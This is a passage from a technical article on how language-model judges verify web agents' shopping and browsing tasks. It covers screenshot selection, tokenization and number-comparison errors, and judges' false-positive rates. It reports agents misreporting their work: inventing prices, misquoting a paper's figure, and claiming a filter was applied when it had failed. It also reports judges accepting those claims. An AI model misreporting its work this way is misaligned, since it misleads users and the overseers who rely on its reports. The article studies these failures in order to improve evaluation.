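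A judge that keeps only the last few screenshots can miss a price shown early on. A judge that ranks all the screenshots in a single list can also miss the price if too many screenshots about other requirements rank above it. In a hypothetical hotel task with several requirements, thirty screenshots might show the agent comparing locations, while only one shows the final price with taxes. If the judge has room for only thirty, the location screenshots could crowd out the one with the price.

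Rosset and colleagues designed the Universal Verifier to choose screenshots separately for each criterion in its rubric. It works in four steps:

1. A language model looks at each screenshot and scores its relevance to every criterion.
2. For each criterion, the system keeps the highest-scoring screenshots, up to a fixed number.
3. A model examines each selected screenshot and extracts the evidence that bears on that criterion.
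4. A model scores the whole rubric using this evidence.

In one of their examples, an agent has to find the best men's face wash according to GQ or Men's Health and buy it on Amazon. One screenshot from the search for the recommendation scores 10 for identifying the face wash and 0 for both Amazon criteria. A later one scores 0 for identifying the product but 10 for progress towards the purchase. Scoring screenshots separately on each criterion finds the relevant evidence for each, even though no single screenshot supports them all.

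Two other rules favor recent information. If a criterion has a screenshot that scores above 7, the system can ignore earlier ones that score below 5. If two screenshots tie for the last available place, it keeps the later one. Both rules could help when a price changes. Suppose a results page with a "from" price scores 4 for the budget criterion, and the product page, captured after the agent chose a size, scores 8. The system can then drop the results page, which removes the outdated price and leaves the current one.

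The method still depends on accurate scores. If the model gives the results page a 6 instead of a 4, that page can stay in the selection, and a later step has to determine which price applies. If the rubric has one broad criterion, such as "find a suitable hotel", screenshots of the hotel's rooms may again displace the one that shows its price. A separate criterion for the budget makes the system more likely to look for the price. No selection method can recover a price that the agent never displayed.

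Checking this carefully also takes more computation than using a single-pass judge. Rosset and colleagues describe a typical attempt with 47 screenshots and three criteria, for which the system selected ten different screenshots. Checking the attempt took 65 language-model calls, although many could run at the same time.

### Comparing the agent's claim with the page

Even with the right screenshot, a judge may accept the agent's number without checking it carefully. When a model sees the screenshots alongside the agent's claim, it may use them to justify the claim even if the agent had no basis for it. The Universal Verifier therefore scores each criterion twice. The first pass uses only the text of the agent's actions to check whether the claims follow from what the agent did. The second pass adds the screenshots, which take precedence over the agent's claims. If the two passes differ,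 the agent may have invented or misreported something.

Rosset and colleagues illustrate this with a task about an image-captioning model on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The user wanted to know the model's main applications and how it performed compared with other models. The agent followed a link to the research paper, whose abstract reported a 2.8% improvement in CIDEr, a score for caption quality. In its final answer, the agent gave the improvement as 6.2%.

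The claim could look sound from the action record alone, because the agent had opened a relevant source and reported the right kind of figure. The screenshot of the abstract showed that the figure was wrong. Rosset and colleagues call the error subtle and say that even people are likely to miss it. The user had set no numeric limit in this task, but the same mistake could decide the verdict in a task that had one. If the user had asked for a method that improved the score by at least 5%, the agent's figure would have met the requirement and the true figure would not have.

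The Universal Verifier's instructions distinguish this kind of error, a contradiction, from a fabrication, where the agent makes a claim with no evidence, such as a price that appears in none of the screenshots. *Shopping Companion* reports a similar case from the solar equipment task. The agent quoted $160.94 for an inverter and $2.44 for a WiFi module, but neither price was in the shop data it had received. An invented price counts as a failure under the Universal Verifier's rules, but the WebVoyager judge, as noted earlier, could accept it.

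Rosset and colleagues attribute their judge's accuracy to the cumulative effect of its design choices, so its overall results don't show how much the two passes contribute. The method can also fail to catch a number that is real but belongs to something else. If an agent reports the "from" price on a results page, the screenshot will show that price, and the judge may accept it in both passes even though the version in the cart costs more.

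To catch this, the judge has to record what each number refers to as well as its value. For the hiking boots, it would label $94.99 as the lowest price in the listing and $104.99 as the price in size 10, then compare only $104.99 with the user's limit.

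## Comparing the value with the limit

Once a judge has the right price and limit, it still has to compare them. An ordinary program always evaluates 104.99 < 100 correctly, but a language model writes its answer as text, drawing on what it learned about numbers in training, and can get even a simple comparison wrong. The risk depends on the model, how the two numbers are formatted and how close they are.

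### How numbers become tokens

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which the model handles as single units. A common word is usually one token, while a number may be one or several.

Many tokenizers use byte pair encoding. It starts with single characters, finds the neighboring pair that occurs most often in a large sample of text, merges that pair into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Which numbers get their own token is haphazard. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) gives the example of GPT-3, whose vocabulary may have a token for 710 but none for 711.

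Developers later adopted fixed rules for splitting numbers into tokens. Google's PaLM and Meta's Llama 1 and 2 give every digit its own token. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split a long number into groups of three digits, starting from the left, so any shorter group comes at the end. In this table, slashes mark the token boundaries, and punctuation forms separate tokens.

| Text | One token per digit | Groups of three digits from the left |
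|---|---|---|
| 104.99 | 1 / 0 / 4 / . / 9 / 9 | 104 / . / 99 |
| 1,299.00 | 1 / , / 2 / 9 / 9 / . / 0 / 0 | 1 / , / 299 / . / 00 |
| 1299.00 | 1 / 2 / 9 / 9 / . / 0 / 0 | 129 / 9 / . / 00 |
| 4.5 | 4 / . / 5 | 4 / . / 5 |

A rating such as 4.5 is split into the same tokens under both rules, so the choice between them can't explain a mistake about 4.4 and 4.5. The choice matters more for prices of four or more digits written without a comma. Suppose the limit is "under $999" and the page lists the price as $1299. Under the three-digit rule, the price begins with the token 129 and the limit is the token 999. A model that relied too heavily on those two tokens would accept an item that is $300 over the limit. This example shows how such an error could arise, but it isn't evidence that judges make it.

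WebJudge and the WebVoyager judge get prices mainly from screenshots, which don't pass through the text tokenizer. A price becomes text tokens when the model writes it down, for example in its reasons for keeping a screenshot. The experiments below all use typed numbers, so they apply most directly to a judge that has already written out both the price and the limit.

### Commas and addition

Singh and Strouse tested whether where the tokenizer splits a number affects a model's arithmetic. They gave 90 addition problems, with numbers of seven to nine digits, to the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each problem followed eight solved examples. In one condition the numbers had no commas, so the tokenizer grouped the digits from the left. In the other, commas forced it to group them from the right, as people do.

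| | No commas | Commas |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.6% correct | 97.8% correct |
| GPT-4 | 84.4% correct | 98.9% correct |

The commas might instead have helped because they are familiar from ordinary writing or because extra tokens give the model more steps of computation. The researchers tested both explanations with GPT-3.5. Other separators, such as "#" and "$", worked about as well as commas when they grouped the digits from the right. Extra tokens that left the grouping unchanged did not produce the improvement.

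The errors also suggested that the grouping was the cause. The sum of 8302080 and 3529456 is 11831536, which has one more digit than either number. When the digits are grouped in threes from the left, the two numbers begin with 830 and 352 and the sum with 118, so the sum's groups don't line up with theirs by place value. On problems like this, GPT-3.5's accuracy without commas fell to 8.25%. Its wrong answers almost always had the first three digits right and the fourth, which starts the second token, wrong. When the researchers prompted the model to repeat the problem with commas before solving it, it did nearly as well as when they supplied the commas.

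The effect was weaker in GPT-4's June 2023 version and stronger again in GPT-4 Turbo, which Singh and Strouse presumed to be a smaller model. All of these models are now old, and the experiment tested addition rather than comparison. A model has to align two numbers from the right to add them, but it can compare whole numbers of equal length by starting from the left and stopping at the first difference. Grouping digits from the left should therefore do less harm in comparison. Using commas consistently in a judge's notes is easy, but this experiment doesn't show that it would improve the judge's comparisons.

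Later work found errors even when the tokenizer doesn't split the numbers. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, has a single token for each whole number from 0 to 999. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024), Levy and Geva asked it to pick the larger of two such numbers that differed in only one digit, such as 121 and 171.

| Digit that differs | Wrong answers | Error rate |
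|---|---|---|
| units | 259 of 4,491 | 6% |
| tens | 140 of 4,491 | 3% |
| hundreds | 356 of 4,410 | 8% |

The model made the most errors on the third group, where the numbers are at least 100 apart. That group should have been the easiest if the model placed numbers along a line and compared their positions. Levy and Geva hypothesize that the model represents a number digit by digit, even when the number arrives as one token. A judge built on such a model could therefore miss even a large overrun, because a price of $348 differs from a limit of $248 in only one digit, just as $249 does.

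### Why 9.11 can look larger than 9.9

The best-known comparison error is judging 9.11 to be bigger than 9.9. Java Tech Enthusiast, in *LLMs Misjudge Simple Number Comparison*, credits its discovery to the prompt engineer Riley Goodside, who asked several models which number was bigger. GPT-4o, Gemini Advanced and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, leading models at the time, chose 9.11.

The correct way to compare 9.9 with 9.11 is to give both the same number of decimal places, so that 9.9 becomes 9.90. The whole parts are equal, and 9 is greater than 1 in the tenths place, so 9.9 is larger. The mistaken method also compares the whole parts first, but then treats the digits after the decimal point as whole numbers. This makes 9.11 seem larger, because 11 is greater than 9.

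Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, attributes the mistake to the tokenizer. In this account, the model receives 9.11 as 9 / . / 11 and 9.9 as 9 / . / 9. Because the first two tokens match, it compares 11 with 9. Ni does not test this explanation, and three kinds of evidence suggest it is incomplete.

*Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) includes the reasoning that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, wrote when comparing 9.11 with 9.8. The model correctly noted that both whole parts were 9, then argued that .11 was greater than .8 because 11 was greater than 8. The paper uses the example to show the value of letting a model call outside tools. The example also shows that written reasoning doesn't help if the model writes out the wrong rule. Qwen3, the next generation of this model family, splits numbers mostly into single digits. If Qwen2.5 does too, it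 received 11 as two tokens and must have combined the digits itself.

Changing only the format of the prompt can also change which number a model says is bigger. In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Sandoval (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether 9.8 or 9.11 was bigger. The model was always wrong when the prompt used the labels "Q:" and "A:", and always right in a simpler format that ended with "Answer:". In the chat format it was wrong 95% of the time, although the paper's introduction gives 100%. Sandoval ran each format 1,000 times with the model's randomness turned off, so each set of runs is closer to one repeated observation than to 1,000 separate tests.

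Sandoval's other number pairs are the third kind of evidence. If the model simply treated the digits after the point as whole numbers, it should have failed on every pair in this table.

| Pair | Larger number | Larger under the mistaken rule | Llama's answer in the "Q:" format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | 9.8 | 9.11 | wrong |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | 8.7 | 8.12 | right |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | 7.9 | 7.85 | right |
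| 3.4 and 3.25 | 3.4 | 3.25 | right |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | 10.9 | 10.11 | wrong |

The same table is hard to reconcile with a rival explanation, that a model trained on many version numbers and dates might apply their ordering to decimals. Software version 9.11 comes after version 9.9, and September 11 comes after September 9. Version 8.12 likewise comes after version 8.7, and August 12 comes after August 7, yet the model compared 8.7 and 8.12 correctly. A special association with 9/11, the date of the 2001 attacks, could explain the first row but not the last. Both failures involve a number ending in .11, but five pairs are too few to show whether that matters.

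Some models also make the opposite mistake and treat version numbers as decimals, which gives the version-number account some support. When 16x Eval, a model-testing site, asked which *version* was bigger, 9.9 or 9.11, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose 9.9 and explained its answer with decimal arithmetic. Claude Sonnet 4 correctly chose 9.11, but its explanation also confused the version number with a decimal. The models could evidently order these numbers as decimals or as versions, and could pick the wrong method. A judge that did so could wrongly reject version 9.11 when a user had asked for software "version 9.9 or later".

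Sandoval also looked for the cause inside the model. A model like Llama processes text in layers, and each layer uses a mechanism called attention to combine information from different tokens. When he copied the attention output of one layer from the working format into the failing one, the model answered correctly every time. So the model could compare the two numbers, but the format of the question kept it from doing so. He also claims that the even-numbered parts of that layer's attention handle numerical comparison and the odd-numbered parts do not. That claim deserves caution because he tested one small model, mainly on one pair of numbers, and the repair didn't work for 10.9 and 10.11.

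### The error in current models

Current leading models appear to get this question right. In a poll by Opper, an AI company, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3 all answered that 9.11 is not bigger than 9.9. In a second Opper poll, *is 9.9 bigger than 9.12?*, every model also answered correctly. This evidence is thin, because each model answered once and the question is now so famous that a model may have seen it, with the right answer, in training.

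In one of the correct answers, Grok 4.3 wrote that 9.90 is greater than 9.12 because of the *hundredths* digit, although the digits it compared, 9 and 1, are in the tenths place. A judge that checks only whether the verdict is right would miss this error.

Ni writes that even the most advanced models often get such comparisons wrong, but doesn't report results for 9.11 and 9.9. The failures with documented outputs come from older models. The models in Opper's polls explained their votes, so their answers don't show how they would do if limited to one word. Some developers similarly ask judges for only a verdict, to save time and money.

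Judges rarely make this mistake with prices, because shops normally show two digits for cents. Even a model that compares 90 with 11 will probably see that $9.90 is more than $9.11. The mistake is more likely with ratings and measurements, because the page and the user may use different numbers of decimal places. If the user wants a rating of at least 4.5 and the page shows 4.45, a judge making this mistake compares 45 with 5 and passes the item. If the user wants a laptop under 1.25 kg and the page lists 1.3 kg, the judge compares 3 with 25 and again passes it.

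A judge can avoid this by writing both numbers with the same number of decimal places before comparing them, such as 4.45 and 4.50. Chetverina (2026), in *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning*, proposes building this step into the tokenizer. Her scheme would pad the fractional parts of 0.19 and 0.9 with zeros to make 190 and 900, each with a marker for its place value. She hasn't yet tested whether models trained this way make fewer mistakes. The instruction to add zeros can also go in the judge's prompt, which requires no change to the model.

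### Comparing quantities with units

Many limits also involve units, such as a suitcase under 22 inches or a bottle of at least 500 milliliters. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (June 2026), Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues studied how models compare such quantities. They tested seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, the values a model learns in training. Three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models and two Olmo 3 models were base models, which are trained only to continue text. The other two were Qwen3 models trained further to follow instructions.

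The questions took the form "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?", with "heavier" replacing "larger" for weights. The numbers ranged from 0.001 to just under 10,000 and always had three decimal places. The researchers used five sets of units: metric lengths, imperial lengths, metric weights, and mixtures of metric and imperial units for both lengths and weights. The model had to reply with one of the two quantities, without working out a conversion first.

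To measure how close two quantities were, Sasaki and colleagues used the logarithm of their ratio. For quantities with numbers r₁ and r₂, in units of size s₁ and s₂, the margin is

margin = log r₁ − log r₂ + log s₁ − log s₂.

A positive margin means the first quantity is larger. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the margin is log(110) − log(1.2) + log(0.01) − log(1), or about −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly larger. The logarithms are base 10, so a margin of 1 means the first quantity is ten times the second.

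The researchers sorted 5,000 questions into 18 groups by the margin between the quantities being compared. Every model did well when the margin was large and became less accurate as it approached zero. Accuracy also tended to be lower when a question mixed metric and imperial units. When both quantities used the same system, models generally handled metric lengths better than imperial ones, perhaps because converting between metric units only requires moving the decimal point.

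Wording made a smaller difference. Models tended to do better when the question came before the quantities rather than after them, and when the unit was written as "centimeter" rather than "cm". Asking for the larger quantity usually worked better than asking for the smaller one. The result for question order conflicts with Java Tech Enthusiast's account of the 9.11 error, in which putting the numbers first often corrected the answer, so developers of judges can't assume that one order is always safer.

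The Qwen3 models read numbers mostly digit by digit, while the Olmo 3 models read them mainly in groups of three. Both families showed the same decline near the boundary, so the way digits are grouped doesn't seem to be the main cause.

### What the models do instead of converting

A person would convert both quantities to the same unit and then compare them. Sasaki and colleagues suspected that the models instead combined two rough cues: which number is larger and which unit is larger. The cues agree for 5 m and 2 cm, so the answer is easy. They conflict for 110 cm and 1.2 m, because 110 is the larger number but the meter is the larger unit.

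To test this idea, the researchers recorded how strongly a model preferred each answer and fitted simple statistical models to predict that preference. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average every time. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths. Close questions are those with a margin between −0.2 and 0.2.

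| Information used to predict the model's preference | R², all questions | R², close questions |
|---|---|---|
| true margin | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| size of each quantity on a common scale | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| exact differences between the numbers and between the units | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| only which number is larger and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 |

The true margin was bound to predict the model's preferences less well on close questions, because it varies little among them. The last row is more informative, because it shows that the researchers could still predict those preferences well there when they knew only which number and which unit were larger, but not by how much. This pattern would not appear if the model converted the units exactly.

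The researchers then identified patterns in the models' internal activity that track the difference between the two numbers and the difference between the two units. They replaced those patterns with ones recorded during other questions and checked whether the answer changed as expected from the two cues. With Qwen3-4B-Base and metric lengths, the answer changed as expected in about 88% to 96% of cases across several layers and repeated runs, compared with 50% expected by chance. The same method worked less well when it targeted each quantity's size on a common scale. Sasaki and colleagues note that the results support the cue account but do not prove that it is the exact mechanism.

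Comparing only which number is larger and which unit is larger can fail. Suppose the user wants a suitcase under 22 inches (55.9 cm) tall. A 55 cm suitcase meets the limit, but a 57 cm one does not. Both numbers are larger than 22, and both are in centimeters, a smaller unit than the inch. A model that used only these two cues would give both suitcases the same verdict and be wrong about one of them.

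A model that writes out a unit conversion can correctly compare close values given in different units. Sasaki and colleagues looked at sample outputs from a Qwen3 model trained to reason at length before answering. Given 4.597 cm and 46.431 mm, the model converted the first to 45.97 mm and correctly chose the second. The samples don't provide an accuracy rate, but they suggest that a judge should write both values in the same unit before comparing them.

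### Prices, ratings and sizes

Margins in typical shopping tasks are small by this measure. A margin of 0.2 means one quantity is about 58% larger than the other, and the researchers treated any smaller difference as close.

| Value and limit | Difference from the limit | Logarithmic margin | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| $104.99, limit $100 | 5.0% over | 0.021 | same |
| 4.4 stars, minimum 4.5 | 2.2% under | −0.010 | same |
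| size 11, maximum 10.5 | 4.8% over | 0.020 | same |
| 57 cm, limit 22 inches | 2.0% over | 0.009 | mixed |
| $180, limit $100 | 80% over | 0.255 | same |

Only the last item lies outside the close range. On a five-star scale with a minimum of 4.5, even a 3-star product falls within that range. Near misses in shopping therefore fall close to the most difficult point in this study, as do many results that a user would consider clearly wrong.

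A small model won't necessarily get all of them wrong. The suitcase is the only item in the table whose number and unit conflict. The boots' price and the budget are both in dollars, so the larger number is also the larger amount, and the cue gives the right answer. Levy and Geva's results also suggest that closeness isn't the whole problem. Their numbers had no units, and Llama 3 8B made slightly fewer mistakes on pairs that differed in the ones digit than on those that differed in the hundreds digit. The two studies used different models and questions, but together they give more reason to worry about a limit in inches and a page in centimeters than about two prices in the same currency.

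Neither study tested currencies, star ratings or clothing sizes. Unlike length conversions, exchange rates change from day to day, so a model can't get the current rate from its training. Clothing sizes may have no fixed conversion, because charts can differ between brands.

Models may also treat the size of an overrun logarithmically. Sasaki and colleagues recovered the logarithmic margin from a model's internal activity much more accurately than the ordinary difference. If judges work the same way, $5 over a $100 budget would look about as close as $50 over a $1,000 budget, though the user may see these very differently.

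### Stronger models and crowded pages

The experiments above on internal representations and units used models much smaller than those developers would normally choose as judges. Ni tested stronger ones: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3, the last at both minimal and high reasoning settings. One set of tests covered isolated tasks, including comparing, converting and calculating with whole numbers, decimals, fractions and scientific notation.

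| | Numbers of ordinary length | Longer numbers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.6% | 40.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3, minimal reasoning | 92.5% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 3, high reasoning | 86.4% | 85.0% |

These scores combine 44 kinds of task, many of them harder than checking a price, so they are not error rates for a judge. Extra reasoning helped Gemini greatly with long numbers but slightly reduced its accuracy on shorter ones, and it used about 21 times as many tokens. Because prices and ratings are short, a developer might gain little from paying for more reasoning if the judge already has the two values in the same format.

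Ni tested decimal comparisons separately and found that Claude Opus 4.6 kept at least 90% accuracy on much longer numbers than the other two models did. Ni attributes such differences to the models' tokenizers, but the models also differ in their training data and methods, and the tests didn't vary the tokenizer alone.

A judge also has to compare the value with the limit when many other numbers are present. Ni's second set of tests were closer to this task, with calculations inside passages of text and questions about lists of numbers.

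| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3, minimal | Gemini 3, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain arithmetic | 84.2% | 71.0% | 77.0% | 77.2% |
| arithmetic in context | 84.8% | 73.2% | 77.2% | 77.0% |
| long list of numbers | 98.3% | 33.9% | 66.3% | 69.2% |

Context alone made almost no difference to the arithmetic. The gaps between the models were much larger on lists. Claude Opus 4.6 beat GPT-5.4 on isolated tasks but scored about a third as high on lists. A short test with two prices could therefore lead a developer to choose the wrong model for reading a long results page.

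Irrelevant numbers can also cause errors. Ni cites a 2024 experiment in which adding unnecessary numerical details to school math problems reduced some models' accuracy by as much as 65%. Those models are out of date, but a shop page contains many similar distractions. None of these tests used a web agent's trajectory.

### When the model notices the violation

Strong models can also make the comparison correctly and still accept a result that breaks the limit. Yang and Wang (2026) demonstrated this in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*. They asked 12 recent models to analyze steel beams under load and spinning disks. In some problems, the load or speed exceeded what the beam or disk could withstand by 0.01% to 30%. The models had to mark each problem "solved" or "cannot solve".

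In separate questions, the researchers asked the models to calculate the limits themselves. The largest typical error for any model was 0.014%, far too small to hide a 10% violation, but some models still accepted impossible problems. The table covers the main tests, in which the prompt didn't warn that a problem might be impossible.

| Model | Impossible beams rejected | Impossible disks rejected | Limits calculated precisely enough |
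|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 of 20 | 18 of 18 | 10 of 10 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 20 of 20 | 18 of 18 | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 of 20 | 17 of 18 | 10 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 of 20 | 17 of 18 | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 of 20 | 9 of 18 | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 20 | 5 of 18 | 9 of 10 |

Yang and Wang examined 74 replies in which Opus 5, Opus 4.8 or Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted an impossible problem. In 27 of them, the model reported "solved" even though it had stated the violation or written down a limit below the given load or speed. In another 29, the model's answers fitted a changed version of the problem, such as a beam with a stronger section at its support. The remaining 18 showed no sign that the model had checked the limit. A judge could make similar mistakes by noting that the boots cost $104.99 and passing them anyway, or by treating the budget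 as "about $100".

In one series of beam problems, Fable 5.1 accepted all six beams that were 0.03% over the limit and rejected all six that were 0.1% over. It may have treated the smaller excess as rounding, which would be reasonable if the stated figures were approximate. A tolerance of 0.1% would rarely matter, since it is only ten cents on a $100 budget. But rounding can't explain why other models accepted beams that were 10% to 30% over the limit.

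The form of the question made a large difference. In a follow-up with new problems, Yang and Wang asked only whether the beam or disk could reach the stated load or speed. Opus 5 rejected all 40 impossible designs it received, Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected all 20 of its impossible beams, and neither rejected a valid design. When the same models had to give a full answer to the same problems, they accepted some of the impossible designs.

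The comparison with web judging is imperfect because these models were solving problems rather than reviewing another system's work, and they had to calculate each limit instead of reading it from the user's request. A single "solved" label also covered several answers. For a beam, three of the four requested quantities remained valid beyond the limit, which may have encouraged the model to accept the whole problem. A judge is in a similar position when the boots meet every requirement except the price.

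A judge's developer could therefore ask "Is $104.99 under $100?" separately from "Did the agent complete the task?", and require the second answer to be consistent with the first. This may not work equally well with every model. In the follow-up, Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always answered the narrower question correctly, but GPT-6-Luna did not.

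## How often judges pass results that break a limit

To measure how often judges miss a broken numeric limit, researchers would need to collect attempts whose results break one and count how many the judge passes. The published rates below instead cover all of a judge's errors, or its errors on every kind of requirement.

A judge's overall false positive rate can be much lower than its rate for near misses. Suppose that in 80 of 100 failed attempts the agent never found a suitable product, and in the other 20 it chose one slightly over budget. A judge that passes 4 of the first group and 12 of the second has a false positive rate of 16% overall but 60% for near misses. A judge that reads prices well but overlooks unfinished steps might show the opposite pattern.

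### Precision below 70%

Lù and colleagues had six experts label 1,302 attempts by four language models acting as web agents, and tested 12 judges against those labels. The best judge, GPT-4o given the accessibility tree of the final page, had a precision of 69.8%, and the weakest had 52.5%. So at least three in ten of the attempts that each judge passed had failed.

Precision depends on how often the agents succeed, so these figures don't directly give the false positive rate. It can be estimated from a breakdown of the labels by Rosset and colleagues, which lists 356 successes and 946 failures, or about 266 failures for every 100 successes. Out of every 100 successes and 266 failures, the GPT-4o judge passed 83 successes and 36 failures, so its false positive rate was about 14%. The same calculation gives a range of roughly 13% to 28% across the 12 judges. These are estimates because the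 judges' scores may cover only the 1,106 attempts set aside for testing, where the share of successes could differ slightly.

The judges did worse on the tasks closest to shopping. In VisualWebArena, one of the five task collections, 56 of the 100 tasks were on a shopping or classified-ads site, and no judge's precision exceeded 64.8%. On a set of 18 basic office-software tasks, precision ranged from 77.3% to 100%. Prices may not explain the gap, because VisualWebArena also requires the agent to recognize products from pictures.

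Wrong passes can make an agent look much better than it is. On WebArena, another of the collections, the experts found that an agent running on Qwen2.5-VL succeeded in 33.3% of tasks, while the GPT-4o judge passed 52.6%.

Lù and colleagues also reviewed some of the judges' mistakes and found that judges easily accepted an agent's mistaken account of its own work. In one office task, the agent had to filter a list by an ID. It failed several times, then wrote that it had applied the filter. The judge repeated this claim and passed the attempt. A judge could make the same mistake about a price filter that never took effect.

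A judge can wrongly pass a shopping result without misreading a number. In another example, a user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent found the right cereal, which met the price requirement, but stopped after putting it in the cart. The judge wrote that the agent had purchased it.

### Three judges on the same attempts

Rosset and colleagues compared the WebVoyager judge, WebJudge and their own Universal Verifier on two sets of attempts by Fara-7B, a small web agent from Microsoft. In-house experts labeled the 140 attempts in the first set. Annotators managed by Browserbase, an outside company where one of Rosset's co-authors works, labeled the second set, which has 106 attempts at Online-Mind2Web tasks.

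| Judge | Model | First set: failures passed | First set: successes rejected | Second set: failures passed | Second set: successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

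The published rates imply that the first set had 81 successes and 59 failures. The WebVoyager judge therefore passed about 27 of the failures and WebJudge about 13, both with their original models. The Universal Verifier passed one or none, depending on the run.

Giving the older judges a newer model made them stricter without making them much more accurate overall. With GPT-5.2, WebJudge's false positive rate on the first set fell from 22% to 7%, but the share of real successes it rejected rose from 33% to 57%. Its agreement with the human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, fell from 0.44 to 0.33. The WebVoyager judge also rejected many more successes, although its kappa rose from 0.31 to 0.43. The Universal Verifier's kappa was 0.64.

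Rosset and colleagues conclude that their Universal Verifier does better because of its design, especially how it selects screenshots, and not just because it uses a stronger model. Their tests with other models partly support this. With GPT-4o, the verifier passed 36% of the failures in the first set, while the WebVoyager judge passed 45% using the same model. With o4-mini, it passed 15%, compared with 22% for WebJudge. It also rejected fewer successes than the older judge in both comparisons.

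The design helped with every model tested, but it didn't bring the false positive rate close to zero by itself. The same verifier passed more than a third of the failures with GPT-4o and almost none with GPT-5.2. GPT-5.4, though newer, did worse than GPT-5.2, with a false positive rate of 6.8%, or 4 of the 59 failures. The 1% figure therefore may not apply when the Universal Verifier is used with a different model.

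Even when a judge has a low false positive rate, many of its passes can be wrong if few attempts succeed. The published rates for the second set imply only 17 successes and 89 failures. The Universal Verifier would pass about 12 of the successes and 7 of the failures, so roughly 38% of its passes would be wrong. The WebVoyager judge with GPT-4o would pass about 15 of the successes and 53 of the failures, so 78% of its passes would be wrong.

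### How far to trust the labels

The Universal Verifier's result on the first set is probably better than it would be on new attempts, because its developers used those 140 attempts to improve it. The lead researcher ran 32 experiments over about three weeks and checked successive versions against human labels. The final design may therefore be partly fitted to the peculiarities of those attempts. The rise from 1% to 8% on the second set fits this explanation, but the tasks and annotators also changed.

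The second set has a different weakness. The annotators judged each attempt both before and after reading the Universal Verifier's reasoning, and the comparison with the older judges uses the later labels, which the verifier had influenced.

| Universal Verifier compared with | Failures passed | Successes rejected | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| labels made before seeing its verdict | 5% | 62% | 0.39 |
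| labels made after seeing its verdict | 4% | 35% | 0.63 |

The false positive rate hardly changed. The 4% comes from the comparison with the annotators, while the 8% in the earlier table is an average over three runs. The choice of labels matters much more for successes. Although the verifier had a low false positive rate, it rejected 62% of the attempts that the annotators first judged successful.

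The revised labels may also make the older judges look worse. The published figures imply that the annotators first counted about 30 of the 106 attempts as successes and later only 17. Any of the other 13 that an older judge had passed became a wrong pass after the revision. A rough lower bound assumes that the first labels were right about all 13 and that the older judges had passed every one. Even then, the WebVoyager judge would have passed about 40 of 76 failures, or 53% instead of 60%, and WebJudge would have passed about 23 of 76, or 30% instead of 40%.

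Many of the changed labels were probably corrections. In the Porsche search described earlier, for example, the annotator missed the cheaper car and wrongly passed the result. The Universal Verifier, a language-model judge, found the car and corrected the error.

The annotator's published comments describe four tasks. Price decided the result only in the Porsche search, and no result depended on a rating or a size. In another task, an agent listed the services available at several UPS pickup points. The annotator accepted the list because it sounded like what UPS normally offers, then found that none of the screenshots showed those services. A judge checking a budget could similarly assume, for example, that a large shop delivers for free.

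Careful people often disagree about whether an attempt succeeded. In the second set, two annotators working independently gave the same verdict on 79.6% of the attempts, with a kappa of 0.57. Lù and colleagues' experts agreed on 89.3% of the attempts that two of them labeled. With this much disagreement, a difference of a few percentage points between two judges may come from the labels.

Rosset and colleagues also reviewed 30 of the attempts that Lù and colleagues' experts had labeled successful, and considered 8 of them failures. In one, the user had asked for an item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, and the agent chose one with a mobile screenshot. If the reviewer was right, the earlier study counted some wrong passes as correct, and the judges' true precision was even lower. But the sample is small, and only one expert reviewed it, using rules that Rosset and colleagues had written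 for their own verifier. They call 8 in 30 a false positive rate of about 27%, although that term usually means the share of failures that were labeled successful.

A larger comparison treats the Universal Verifier's verdicts as correct instead of using human labels. It covers 2,957 attempts by Fara-7B and an agent running on GPT-5. On Online-Mind2Web, the benchmark's own judge passed 23% of the Fara-7B attempts that the verifier rejected, and 49% of the rejected attempts by the GPT-5 agent. A stronger agent may produce more convincing failures, perhaps including more near misses.

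The verifier's strictness could explain much of that difference. It passed 15.8% of the Fara-7B attempts and 48.6% of the GPT-5 attempts. Suppose it wrongly rejects about 31% of real successes for both agents, as it did on the second set, and never passes a failure. Then about 8% of the rejected Fara-7B attempts and about 42% of the rejected GPT-5 attempts were successes. The benchmark's judge would be right to pass those attempts, but the comparison would count each pass as an error.

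### Broken constraints in phone tasks

In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) come closer to answering the question by sorting some wrong passes by cause. The agents they studied operate Android phones instead of websites, but the judge's work is much the same. Human annotators labeled the 931 attempts, which span 68 apps, as 492 successes and 439 failures.

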